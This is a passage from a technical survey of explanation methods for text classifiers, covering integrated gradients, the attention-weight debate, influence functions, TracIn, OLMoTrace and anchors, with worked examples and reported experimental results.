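IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

where F is the model's output, x the input, x′ the baseline and α the share of the distance covered so far. If the baseline for the film review is an empty text, every word in the review has the value α along the way:

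great: ∫₀¹ (2.0 − 3.0α) dα = 2.0 − 1.5 = +0.5

not: ∫₀¹ (−3.0α) dα = −1.5

Spielberg: ∫₀¹ 1.5 dα = +1.5

As with the Shapley values, the scores add up to 0.5, the difference between the review and the empty text. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness:

Σ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

The word scores from integrated gradients add up to the total change in the model's output because, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, the small changes along a path do. Flat regions of the curve no longer matter much, because the path also crosses the steep part. For the probability of "Great Spielberg film", integrated gradients give "great" 0.243 and "Spielberg" 0.183, which add up to the total change of 0.426.

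The scores for "Spielberg film, not great" equal the Shapley values, but the two methods don't always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients attribute the entire output to the first number, because it is the smaller one all along the path, while Shapley values attribute half to each number. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that the choice between the two answers is somewhat subjective.

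They argue for their method from axioms because every experiment they could think of left it unclear whether the model or the explanation was at fault. One axiom is that two networks with the same output for every input must get the same scores, even if they are built differently. DeepLIFT, an earlier method that sends differences from a baseline back through the layers, violates it. Only methods that add up gradients along some path satisfy this axiom together with completeness and two others. If features with interchangeable roles and equal values must also get equal scores, the path must be straight. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance, so further assumptions are needed to establish that integrated gradients are the right explanation.

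In practice, a computer replaces the integral with a sum over a number of steps. With ten steps, "great" gets 0.35 and "not" −1.65 in the film review, and the scores add up to 0.2 instead of 0.5. It takes 120 steps to bring the total within 5 per cent of 0.5. Developers can therefore use completeness to check whether they have used enough steps. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300, but up to 1,000 for a translation system. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses 500 for the language models Falcon, Llama and Mistral and 1,000 for Qwen, so the method now saves less computation compared with deletion.

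### The choice of baseline for text

A real network represents each word as an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training, rather than as a one or a zero. A word's score is the sum of the scores of its numbers. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline in which all these numbers are zero. Training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings, so an embedding of zero represents a word of no importance. They concede that no real text corresponds to this baseline. The points along the path don't correspond to real texts either, so the objection that LIME queries the model on unnatural inputs also applies to integrated gradients.

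The baseline also determines what the scores explain. If the baseline for the film review is "not great" instead of an empty text, "Spielberg" gets +1.5 and every other word gets 0. These scores explain why the classifier treats two equally unfavourable reviews differently, which is more useful to someone looking for the fault. But a developer would choose that baseline only if they already suspected the name.

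Like Shapley values, integrated gradients give each word a single number, which doesn't show how words combine. Sundararajan and colleagues say they have not addressed interactions between features.

### Questions about images

In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) applied integrated gradients to models that answer questions about images, tables and text passages. They reasoned that people can't check by hand whether a large test set represents the real task, but almost anyone can tell which words in a question matter.

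The image model is a classifier whose 3,000 classes are the most frequent answers in its training data. Its dataset, VQA 1.0, contains 614,163 questions about 204,721 images. The model correctly answered 61.1 per cent of the questions in the validation set (data kept out of training). Mudrakarta and colleagues used an empty question with the same image as the baseline, so that the scores concerned only the question. They skipped questions for which the model gave the same answer to the empty question, since there was no change to explain.

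One question was "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building", and the model correctly answered "very". Only a few words, such as "how" and "bricks", had high scores. The model still answered "very" when asked how spherical the bricks were, or how fast the bricks were speaking. Across the data, the highest-scoring words were mostly ones like "there", "what", "how" and "doing", while informative nouns often scored very low.

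To measure this, Mudrakarta and colleagues deleted all words from the questions except those that most often scored highest. With "color" as the only remaining word, the model kept more than half of its original accuracy. With empty questions it still kept 44.3 per cent, so the image alone was enough for many answers. The generic words probably helped the model settle on a type of answer, such as a colour or a number. In another test, they replaced the subject of each question with a noun that usually scored low, such as "childhood" or "copyrights". The model gave the same answer to 75.6 per cent of the questions it had originally answered correctly.

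They then wrote phrases that contain high-scoring words but add nothing to a question, and put them in front of the questions. For comparison, they did the same with phrases made of low-scoring words, such as "tell me". They also tested the table model this way, and there they tried the phrases at the end of the questions too.

| Questions | Accuracy, images | Accuracy, tables |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.1% | 33.5% |
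| With "in not a lot of words" in front | 35.5% | 20.6% |
| With "in not many words" in front | 32.5% | 15.6% |
| All phrases with high-scoring words combined | 19% | 3.3% |
| All comparison phrases combined | 46.9% | 27.1% |

The comparison phrases show that any extra words do some harm. These phrases are mostly shorter, but length can't explain the whole difference. "Answer this for me" has four words, like "in not many words", but it lowered the image model's accuracy only to 49.8 per cent.

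### Questions about tables and passages

The table model, Neural Programmer, answers a question by selecting four operations and the table columns to apply them to, much like a database query. Its dataset, WikiTableQuestions, contains 22,033 questions about 2,108 Wikipedia tables. When asked which nation earned the most gold medals, the model selected the operation "first", which picks the first row, because of the word "gold". The answer was correct only because the table listed the nations in order of gold medals. When Mudrakarta and colleagues changed the order of the tables' rows, the model's accuracy dropped from 33.5 to 23 per cent.

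Small words triggered operations too. In "what ethnicity is at the top?", the word "at" led the model to select the operation "next", and deleting "at" made the answer wrong. Deleting such words from all questions lowered accuracy to 28.5 per cent, which matters because people often leave them out when they type a search. About 37 per cent of the selected operations didn't depend on the question, since the model selected the same ones when the question was empty. For medal tables, it tended to exclude the last row, presumably because such tables usually end with a row of totals. This can produce a wrong answer when a table has no such row.

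The third model finds the answer to a question in a passage from SQuAD, a collection of 107,700 questions. Jia and Liang had already shown that such models often answer wrongly when the passage contains an extra sentence resembling an answer to the question. Mudrakarta and colleagues used integrated gradients to predict which of these sentences would fool the model. Sentences that lacked a high-scoring noun or adjective fooled it 37 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the others. One question asked where Victoria ranks in Australia by gross state product. Adding a sentence about Adelaide's rank in New Zealand did not change the model's answer, but the answer changed when the sentence also mentioned Australia, the high-scoring word.

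These experiments are also good evidence that the scores reflected what the models computed, because changing low-scoring words usually didn't change the answer and adding high-scoring ones often made it wrong. They don't show that integrated gradients work better than other methods, since Mudrakarta and colleagues didn't try any others. Deleting words one at a time might also have revealed that the image model hardly used the nouns in its questions. The approach later spread to other tasks. *AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021) applies integrated gradients to models that grade essays.

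### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights can also serve as word scores. They take less computation because many language models already produce them in a single run, without gradients or altered texts. The weights add up to 1, and the model uses them to average its internal states at the different positions in the text. Researchers often presented them as heat maps to explain predictions.

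Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain predictions. They mainly used recurrent networks that read each text word by word in both directions. They argued that if attention explains predictions, it should rank words much as other measures of importance do. They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The average τ between attention and gradients was 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for newsgroup messages about baseball and hockey. Rankings from gradients and from deleting one word at a time agreed with each other considerably better.

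In a simpler network, where the state at each position depends only on the word there, τ rose to about 0.65 on both collections. This suggests that the match was poor in the recurrent network because its state at each position also contains information about other words. A high weight at the position of "waste" therefore doesn't mean that "waste" itself was important.

Jain and Wallace also replaced the attention weights while keeping the rest of the model fixed. In one negative film review, the model's attention was on "waste". Randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They also found weights that emphasised "was" instead and produced almost the same prediction. They concluded that a heat map highlighting "waste" would be misleading. One exception was patients whom a model classified as diabetic from their hospital records. A few words in those records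 were decisive, and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the comparison of rankings convincing but objected to the replaced weights. A model computes its attention with parameters trained jointly with all its others. Jain and Wallace set the weights by hand, separately for each text, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce them. Many sets of weights would be expected to lead to the same result, because the film reviews averaged 179 words and the output was a single number.

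So Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete models to imitate the original predictions while keeping their attention as different as possible. This worked, though the differences were less extreme. For film reviews, a model trained this way, with clearly different attention, had an F1 score (an accuracy measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) of 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original.

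Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave the attention weights to a simple model that sees each word in isolation. On film reviews, it reached an F1 score of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.888 when it learned its own, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from an imitation of the original model. The original attention had evidently picked out words useful for the task. But in two collections of news and newsgroup texts, replacing attention with equal weights lowered the original model's score by less than one point, and Wiegreffe and Pinter remark that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".

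The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that their imitations should worry anyone who wants one true, faithful explanation, and they defend attention mainly as a source of plausible explanations. This defence is weak for debugging, because their simple model shows that attention marks words that are informative about the label, while a developer needs to know which words a particular model's prediction depended on. Sundararajan and colleagues had already noted that words can also influence a recurrent network's output through its other internal states, which attention weights don't capture. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone who wants faithful word scores should prefer attention to methods designed to produce them.

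Seven years later, *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes the question as contested, and notes that most of the evidence comes from classifiers rather than models that generate text. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) treats attention maps as a source of hypotheses that researchers must test by intervening in the model.

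### Disagreement between methods

Jain and Wallace judged attention by comparing it with gradients and deletion, although they warned against taking either as the truth. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) checked whether methods designed to score words agree with each other. They compared five such methods, plus attention, on a recurrent network and on DistilBERT, a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models). For each of five datasets, they explained predictions for 500 test inputs and averaged τ over three trained copies of the model. Two of the methods estimate Shapley values, Grad-SHAP with integrated gradients and Deep-SHAP with DeepLIFT.

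| Average τ for film reviews (IMDb) | Recurrent network | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| Attention and integrated gradients | 0.22 | 0.18 |

On the recurrent network, attention stood out for disagreeing with the other methods. On DistilBERT, few pairs of methods agreed unless one was built on the other, and even two estimates of the same Shapley values produced almost unrelated rankings. Low agreement with other methods is therefore not evidence against attention in particular.

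Part of the disagreement comes from τ itself, which weights every pair of words equally. Most words in a long review have scores near zero, and tiny differences determine their order. Neely and colleagues show a sentence for which τ averaged 0.01 although nearly all methods highlighted "technically". But they also cite Krishna and colleagues, who found widespread disagreement even when comparing only the most important features.

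Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop judging attention by its agreement with other methods. They propose trying several methods and having people check which explanations match their intuition. This test selects for plausibility rather than faithfulness, and people could easily prefer a highlight on "great" to one on "Spielberg".

### Built-in preferences

If methods disagree about the same prediction of the same model, some of the differences must come from the methods. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, looked for systematic biases in the methods using data from which a classifier can learn nothing. They generated sequences of 20 items, such as random series of full stops and commas, and labelled them at random. They then trained BERT, a 2018 transformer, and its 2024 successor ModernBERT on 8,000 such sequences, ten times each with different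 random starting values. For 1,000 test sequences, they recorded which item each of six methods scored highest.

As no item or position has any connection with the label, the highest scores should be spread evenly. Kamp and colleagues measured the distance from an even spread on a scale from 0 to 1. For full stops and commas, the preferences for certain positions were:

| Method | BERT | ModernBERT |
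|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| SHAP | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| LIME | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.16 |

On ModernBERT, the plain gradient strongly favoured the start of the sequence. Integrated gradients spread their highest scores more evenly over the positions, but favoured full stops over commas (0.10, against 0.01 for the plain gradient). Averaged over the methods, ModernBERT's explanations were less biased towards particular positions than BERT's on two of three artificial datasets and equally biased on the third, but more biased towards particular items on all three.

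Some of this may come from the models rather than the explanation methods. The output of a classifier trained on random labels may still depend on the first item, and an explanation that highlights that item would then be faithful. Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that their measure, the distance from an even spread, doesn't separate the model's bias from the method's. But the model can't account for the gap between 0.66 and 0.07, because both methods explained the same ten copies of ModernBERT.

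Kamp and colleagues also ran a test on real language, training the models to recognise statements about causes. Both did so almost perfectly (F1 above 0.98). Each input consisted of three sentences that either all described a causal relation or all did not, and each group of three appeared in all six possible orders. If the highest score followed the sentence with the strongest signal, it should have fallen equally often in each position. For BERT, it fell somewhat too often in the last sentence, especially when there was no causal relation. ModernBERT's explanations were mostly more even. However, integrated gradients sometimes gave the highest score to punctuation or to topic words such as "temperature" instead of the verbs that express a cause.

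Two standard tests of faithfulness did not detect the preferences in the artificial data. One removes the highest-scoring word and the other removes everything else, and both measure how much the prediction changes. With models that had learned nothing, the results were close to zero for every method, including the plain gradient, which had a strong position preference.

Comparing methods gave a better warning. In all six combinations of model and artificial dataset, the method whose choice of positions differed most from the others' also had the strongest position preference. The same was true of item preferences in four of the six. A developer has reason to distrust a method that regularly disagrees with all the others, although agreement between methods doesn't prove that they are right.

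## Influential training examples: tracing a shortcut in natural language inference

Word scores can show that a classifier relied on "Spielberg", but not which training examples led it to do so. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov, 2020) ranked training examples by their influence on the predictions of BERT classifiers. For natural language inference, the ranking pointed to a shortcut that word scores did not reveal.

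### The word-overlap shortcut

Given the premise "The judge was paid by the actor", a natural language inference model should predict that the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge" follows. A model can get this right without using grammar if it predicts that a hypothesis follows whenever all its words occur in the premise. But it will then wrongly predict that the same hypothesis follows from "The actor was paid by the judge".

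In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) looked for this shortcut in models trained on MNLI, a standard collection of sentence pairs. They counted 2,158 training pairs that support the shortcut and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't, so a model could handle them by learning a second shortcut about negation, without unlearning the first.

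They then used templates to build HANS, a test set of 30,000 pairs in which the hypothesis uses only words from the premise. The hypothesis follows from the premise in half of the pairs. Four models, including BERT, got nearly all of that half right, but their accuracy on the other half was mostly below 10 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. BERT got every pair wrong when the subject and object had changed places, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

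HANS shows that models behave as if they used the shortcut, but not whether a particular correct answer depends on it or which training examples are responsible.

### How influence functions work

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from statistics to find the training examples responsible for a prediction. They used the trained model to estimate how the loss on a test input would change if one training example were missing, because retraining without each example in turn would take far too long.

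Training looks for the parameters θ̂ that minimise R, the average loss over all n training examples. If one example z gets a little extra weight ε, the minimum moves to new parameters θ̂_ε. The slope at a minimum is zero, so

0 = ∇R(θ̂_ε) + ε∇L(z, θ̂_ε)

When ε is small, the first term is roughly H(θ̂_ε − θ̂), where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R. Solving for the shift in the parameters gives

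θ̂_ε − θ̂ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Multiplying this by the gradient of the test loss gives the influence of z, the change in test loss per unit of extra weight:

I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Removing z is the same as setting ε to −1/n, so it changes the test loss by about −I/n.

The last factor, ∇L(z, θ̂), is the gradient of the loss on the training example, which is close to zero if the model already fits that example well. H⁻¹ determines how far this gradient moves the parameters, given the other training examples. If those examples don't constrain a parameter, a single example can change it a lot. The first factor measures how much the test loss changes when the parameters change.

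For example, suppose a model has a single weight, θ, and predicts θ for each of five training reviews that mention Spielberg. Four are favourable (+1) and one is unfavourable (−1). With the loss ½(y − θ)², where y is the label, training sets θ to the mean of the labels, 0.6. The gradient, θ − y, is then −0.4 for each favourable review and 1.6 for the unfavourable one, and the Hessian H is 1.

| Removed review | New weight after retraining | Exact change | Influence estimate |
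|---|---|---|---|
| One favourable | 0.5 | −0.10 | −0.08 |
| The unfavourable one | 1.0 | +0.40 | +0.32 |

The estimates are a fifth too small because they divide by 5 where the exact calculation divides by 4. With 1,000 reviews, the gap would be 0.1 per cent.

For an unfavourable test review of a Spielberg film, the influence estimates are that removing one of the four favourable training reviews lowers the loss by 0.13, and removing the unfavourable one raises it by 0.51. The unfavourable training review therefore ranks as the most influential, although it kept the weight down and the four favourable reviews caused the fault. Removing all four would change the weight by −1.6, but their separate estimates add up to only −0.32. Influence measures the effect of removing one example while keeping all the others, so it understates the effect of a shortcut that many examples share.

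In a network, H has a row and a column for every parameter and is too big to compute, so Koh and Liang approximate the product of H⁻¹ and the test gradient and reuse it for every training example. Their derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it. Neither is usually true of a network, so they add a small number, called damping, to the diagonal of H to make it invertible. They tested this on an image network that had 2,616 parameters and had not finished converging. For the 100 most influential examples, the estimates had a correlation of 0.86 with the effects of retraining.

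### Finding wrong labels

Odd examples dominate the influence ranking, which helps when the fault is a wrong label. Koh and Liang look for such labels with self-influence, the influence of a training example on its own loss. In the one-weight model, the self-influence of the unfavourable review has a magnitude of 2.56, compared with 0.16 for each favourable review. If the "−1" is a labelling error, someone who checks the examples in descending order of magnitude finds it first.

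They tested this on a spam filter, a logistic regression trained on 4,147 emails, after flipping a random 10 per cent of the labels. A simulated inspector checked part of the training data and corrected any flipped labels in it. Checking emails in order of self-influence repaired the data faster than checking them at random or starting with those that had the highest loss. Ranking by loss is the more serious alternative because it needs no Hessian. The paper gives the results only as curves, averaged over 40 repeats.

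In another experiment, Koh and Liang trained a model on data from 20,000 diabetic patients to predict whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days. Only three of the 24 children in the data had returned. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the 21 who hadn't, leaving four children, three of whom had returned. The resulting model misclassified many children in the test data. The problem wasn't obvious from the model's weights, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the one for being a child. But for a misclassified child, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. Influence functions work best in cases like this, where a few training examples cause the fault and no others resemble them.

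### What influential examples revealed about BERT

The word-overlap shortcut is a harder case because it comes from thousands of pairs. Han and colleagues trained BERT on 10,000 MNLI pairs to predict only whether the hypothesis follows, and it was right on 84.6 per cent of held-out pairs. For comparison, they trained a second BERT on 10,000 sentences from film reviews, and it classified 89.6 per cent of held-out sentences correctly. They explained predictions for 50 of those sentences and for 30 HANS pairs.

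Since the theory doesn't cover networks like BERT, they first checked the scores by retraining. For each test input, they removed a tenth of the training data, chosen by influence or at random, and measured how the model's confidence in its original prediction changed.

| Removed tenth | Film reviews | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Most supporting examples | −6.00% | −11.62% |
| Most opposing examples | +0.17% | +2.01% |
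| Least influential examples | −1.30% | +1.01% |
| Random examples | −1.67% | +0.13% |

Removing the supporting examples had by far the largest effect on both tasks, so the ranking contains information about what the models learned. But each removal covered 1,000 examples, so the check doesn't establish that the first five are in the right order. This matters because a reader sees only a few.

One of the HANS pairs was "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and "The secretary encouraged the manager". BERT correctly predicted that the second follows from the first. Word scores highlighted individual words in the pair, which explains little about a decision that depends on how the two sentences relate. The training examples were more informative. The most supporting one had "Because you're having fun" as both premise and hypothesis. Another paired "Do it now, think 'bout it later" with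 "Don't think about it now, just do it". None of the top examples was about managers or secretaries, but in all of them, supporting and opposing, the two sentences shared many words. Some also reversed the order of phrases, as the test pair does. Han and colleagues concluded that BERT might have relied on word overlap rather than on the relation between active and passive sentences.

To measure this, they plotted the influence of every training example against its word overlap and fitted a quadratic curve. The curve bends upwards if overlap is high among both the strongly supporting and the strongly opposing examples. The coefficient of the squared term averaged 3.28 × 10⁻³ for HANS pairs that BERT classified as entailment and 3.30 × 10⁻³ for those it classified as non-entailment. They concluded that the model detected the overlap even when it predicted non-entailment. For 50 ordinary MNLI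 pairs the coefficient was only 0.65 × 10⁻³, which suggests that BERT relied less on overlap there.

Han and colleagues also negated the hypotheses of HANS pairs, turning "the lawyers saw the professor" into "the lawyers did not see the professor". The coefficient for overlap fell from 3.05 to 0.53 × 10⁻³, and the one for negation rose from −1.13 to 0.27 × 10⁻³. They interpret this as two shortcuts competing. But negation also lowers the overlap itself, since "did", "not" and "see" don't occur in the premise, and the influential examples may just resemble the test input in whatever is conspicuous about it. Han and colleagues accept that finding a feature in the influential examples is necessary but not sufficient to conclude that the model used it. They were also testing a shortcut that McCoy and colleagues had already described, and someone who didn't know about it would have had to notice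 the overlap in a list of unrelated sentences.

Han and colleagues also compared influence with word scores, which they computed by multiplying the gradient by the word's embedding. If the two kinds of explanation agree, deleting the word that most supports a prediction should change the list of influential examples more than deleting any other word. This held for film reviews, where 65 per cent of the ten most influential examples stayed on the list after this deletion, compared with 84 per cent after deleting a word with a middling score. For inference, deleting the word that most opposed the prediction changed the list more (33 per cent stayed) than deleting the most supporting one (46 per cent). Han and colleagues recommend influence functions for tasks like inference, and word scores for tasks like sentiment, where word scores may be enough. The disagreement alone doesn't show which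 explanation is right, but the retraining check supports influence.

### Neighbours and prototypes

Showing the training examples most similar to the input, its nearest neighbours, takes much less computation. For "Spielberg film, not great", these would be reviews that share most of its words. But similarity leaves out two factors in the influence formula: how badly the model fits the training example and the resistance of the other examples. In Koh and Liang's model for distinguishing handwritten ones from sevens, some training sevens lowered the model's confidence that a test image was a seven, yet a plain similarity measure counted every training seven as helpful.

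They also compared two classifiers that correctly recognised the same picture of a fish. For a support vector machine, training images had less influence the further they were from the picture, and nearby fish mostly helped the prediction while nearby dogs mostly hurt it. For a neural network, distance mattered far less, and some of the most helpful training images were dogs. Showing the nearest training images would therefore have been a fair way to explain the support vector machine's prediction, but misleading for the neural network's.

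Neighbours are faithful explanations by design if the model decides by comparing inputs with training examples. Han and colleagues cite deep weighted averaging classifiers, which predict from the labels of the training examples closest to the input. They also cite a network by Croce and colleagues that compares each input with a fixed sample of training examples and presents the most strongly activated ones as the explanation. This is similar to explaining by prototypes, which are examples that each stand for many similar ones, such as a typical favourable review. Models that decide by comparison need a special design, which Han and colleagues warn can reduce accuracy. A prototype can also fail to reveal a shortcut, since the most typical favourable review probably doesn't mention Spielberg.

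### Tracing gradients during training

TracIn, introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020), estimates influence without a Hessian. It follows the loss on a test input throughout training. When a training step uses an example, the parameter update changes the test loss, and TracIn attributes that change to the example. If every step uses one example, the attributed changes add up to the total drop in test loss over training. Integrated gradients have the same property for words, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes TracIn as their counterpart for training examples.

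Replaying the whole training for each test input z′ is impractical, so Garima and colleagues use checkpoints, copies of the parameters saved during training:

TracInCP(z, z′) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇L(wᵢ, z) · ∇L(wᵢ, z′)

Here wᵢ are the parameters at checkpoint i and ηᵢ is the training step size at that checkpoint. If the two gradients point in the same direction, a step that lowers the loss on z also lowers it on z′.

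If training the one-weight model starts from a weight of 0, all five reviews have gradients of the same size at first. Each therefore counts equally, with the four favourable reviews counting against the unfavourable test review and the unfavourable one counting for it. At a weight of 0.6, the unfavourable review counts four times as much as any other. The ordinary reviews that caused the fault therefore get more credit at early checkpoints than at later ones. Garima and colleagues make the related argument that deleting one of several near-copies may change nothing, even though the copies together matter a great deal, so a method that imitates deletion misses their influence.

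One test of TracIn used CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small training images, with 10 per cent of them relabelled as the wrong class that an earlier model scored highest. Checking the first fifth of TracIn's self-influence ranking would find more than 80 per cent of the wrong labels, compared with less than half using influence functions. Both methods used only the network's last layer, since a full Hessian would have taken too much computation.

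TracIn assumes that each training step uses a single example, but real steps use a batch, and *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls the assumption unrealistic. Outliers also remain a problem. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that some have such large gradients that TracIn overestimates their influence.

### Fragile estimates in deep networks

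Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared influence estimates with actual retraining for networks of different sizes. On handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.95 for the small network from Koh and Liang's experiments but 0.24 for ResNet-50, a much deeper one. Without regularisation, a penalty on large weights, the small network's correlation dropped to 0.41. These figures are for the 40 most influential examples and the test image with the highest loss. In a similar experiment with the small network, the estimates were much worse for examples further down the ranking.

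For ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlation was below 0.15. This may be due as much to the retraining as to errors in the estimates. When Basu and colleagues trained the model a little longer on all the data, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679, a change large enough to hide the effect of removing a single training image.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) reply in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that influence functions accurately estimate something other than the effect of retraining without an example. Retraining a network from scratch can lead to a quite different solution, even with the same data. Influence functions start from the finished model, and damping keeps the parameters close to where they were. Bae and colleagues therefore define another standard of comparison, the proximal Bregman response function, which adjusts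 the finished model to raise the loss on the removed example while penalizing changes to the other predictions and large changes to the parameters.

| Correlation with influence estimates (digits) | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the finished model | Proximal response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network with two hidden layers | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

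This is a good defence if the goal is to find mislabelled examples or to explain the model as it is. But a developer still can't rely on the estimate to predict whether deleting an example and retraining will fix a fault. The results of Han and colleagues suggest deleting large groups of examples, since the ranking did predict what happened after retraining without them. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) re-examined the earlier experiments because the cause of the fragility was still unclear.

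Computation time is a harder problem to solve. Han and colleagues froze two thirds of BERT's layers and used a small training set, but computing the scores for one test input still took about ten minutes on a graphics processor. At that rate, scoring the full 393,000 MNLI pairs would take more than six hours for each test input.

### Language models and the limits of text matching

Language models have far more training data. In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) consider influence functions intractable for trillions of words, so they search the training data for text that matches a model's output. Their system works on OLMo, a family of language models whose training data are public. The largest model was trained on 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

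OLMoTrace finds the longest passages of a response that occur word for word in the training data. The search is fast because an index lists every position in the data in alphabetical order of the text that follows it, so passages can be looked up as in a dictionary. The system keeps the passages least likely to occur by chance, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks them with BM25, a standard search formula that gives documents higher scores for shared words, especially rare ones. Tracing a response of about 450 tokens takes 4.5 seconds. If OLMo's response includes the claim that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, a user can open the documents that contain the phrase and check their sources.

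Liu and colleagues chose this approach because they assumed that matching documents are likely to be influential, but they warn users not to interpret a match as a cause. The model might have produced the same sentence without that document, having learned the fact from many paraphrases. For the film classifier, a search for "Spielberg film" would return both favourable and unfavourable reviews without showing which ones raised the weight. Matching can also miss the true source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace often fails to rank the original code first after its variables are renamed, because each new name interrupts the match.

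Influence estimates are still feasible for smaller models and for the later stages of training. In *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) applied two methods, DataInf and LESS, to models with up to about a billion parameters. They ranked 86,600 fine-tuning examples for each of 1,000 test inputs, and saved computation by using only the gradients of a small set of parameters added for fine-tuning. They focused on how to then choose the few examples that a person will read. The highest-ranked examples often include near-duplicates, and they cite Barshan and colleagues' finding that the same outliers tend to rank highly for many different inputs.

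They scored a selection of training examples by how well a weighted average of the examples' gradients reproduces the gradient of the test input. A score of 0 decibels means the average does no better than a gradient of zero, and the squared error grows tenfold for every 10 decibels below that.

| Ten examples selected | Ranked by DataInf | Ranked by BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the ranking | −22.9 dB | +22.2 dB |
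| At random | −2.6 dB | −2.6 dB |
| Bottom of the ranking | −0.1 dB | −1.0 dB |

The most influential examples did far worse than randomly chosen ones, and LESS gave nearly the same result as DataInf. Schoenegger and Roth also tried trading some influence for better coverage of different kinds of example. This gained about three decibels but still left the selections well below random.

Part of the gap probably comes from the score. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, so a few examples with huge gradients produce a huge error, while examples with almost no gradient score near 0 decibels without explaining anything. Among selections that scored above zero, the score had a correlation of 0.58 with how much a training step on the selection strengthened the model's original answer. Over all selections, the correlation was only 0.09.

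Simple word matching performed best by a wide margin, so the data did contain relevant examples, at least in the sense that they shared words with the input. Schoenegger and Roth caution that relevant examples aren't necessarily faithful explanations, and they can't rule out that the matching examples had little or no influence on the model during training.

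## Decision rules: anchors for text classifiers

Word scores and influential training examples explain one prediction, but they don't show which other inputs will get the same prediction. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) illustrate this in *Anchors* using LIME, their earlier method. A neural network classified "This movie is not bad" as positive, and LIME gave "not" a positive score. A reader might conclude that "not" also makes other reviews more likely to be classified as positive, but it had no such effect in a second review.

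They instead propose if-then rules called anchors. An anchor is a set of words whose presence keeps the prediction the same with high probability, even if the rest of the text changes. For the first review, the anchor is "not" and "bad", and for the second, which the network classified as negative, it is "not" and "good". If a new review contains neither pair, the reader knows the rules don't apply to it.

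### What anchors revealed

Most of the paper's text examples show models behaving sensibly. One model labels each word in a sentence with its part of speech. It labelled "play" as a noun in "I went to a play yesterday", and the anchor was that the previous word is a determiner (here "a"). In "I want to play ball", a preceding particle ("to") was enough to label "play" as a verb. Another model translates English into Portuguese, where the word for "this" depends on the gender of the noun. The anchor for the feminine "esta" consisted of "this", "is" and "question", and the Portuguese word for "question" is feminine.

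An anchor exposed a fault in a model that answers questions about images. For a photograph of a dog, the model answered "dog" to "What animal is featured in this picture?" The anchor was the single word "what", and the model also answered "dog" when asked what floor was featured in the picture. Mudrakarta and colleagues used integrated gradients to find similar faults, but a high score for "what" would not have shown that the rest of the question hardly mattered.

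Ribeiro and colleagues also explained a model that predicts whether released prisoners will be arrested again. One anchor predicted rearrest for unmarried black men with one to five priors whose crime was not against property. They concluded that the model would be unfair if courts used it for bail decisions.

### Precision, coverage and the search

Like LIME, the method runs the classifier on altered copies of the text. The possible copies and their probabilities form the perturbation distribution D. Let f be the classifier, x the original text and A a set of words from it, with A(z) = 1 if a copy z contains all of them and 0 otherwise. D(z|A) is the distribution of copies that contain the words in A. Then

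prec(A) = E over z from D(z|A) of [1 if f(z) = f(x), otherwise 0]

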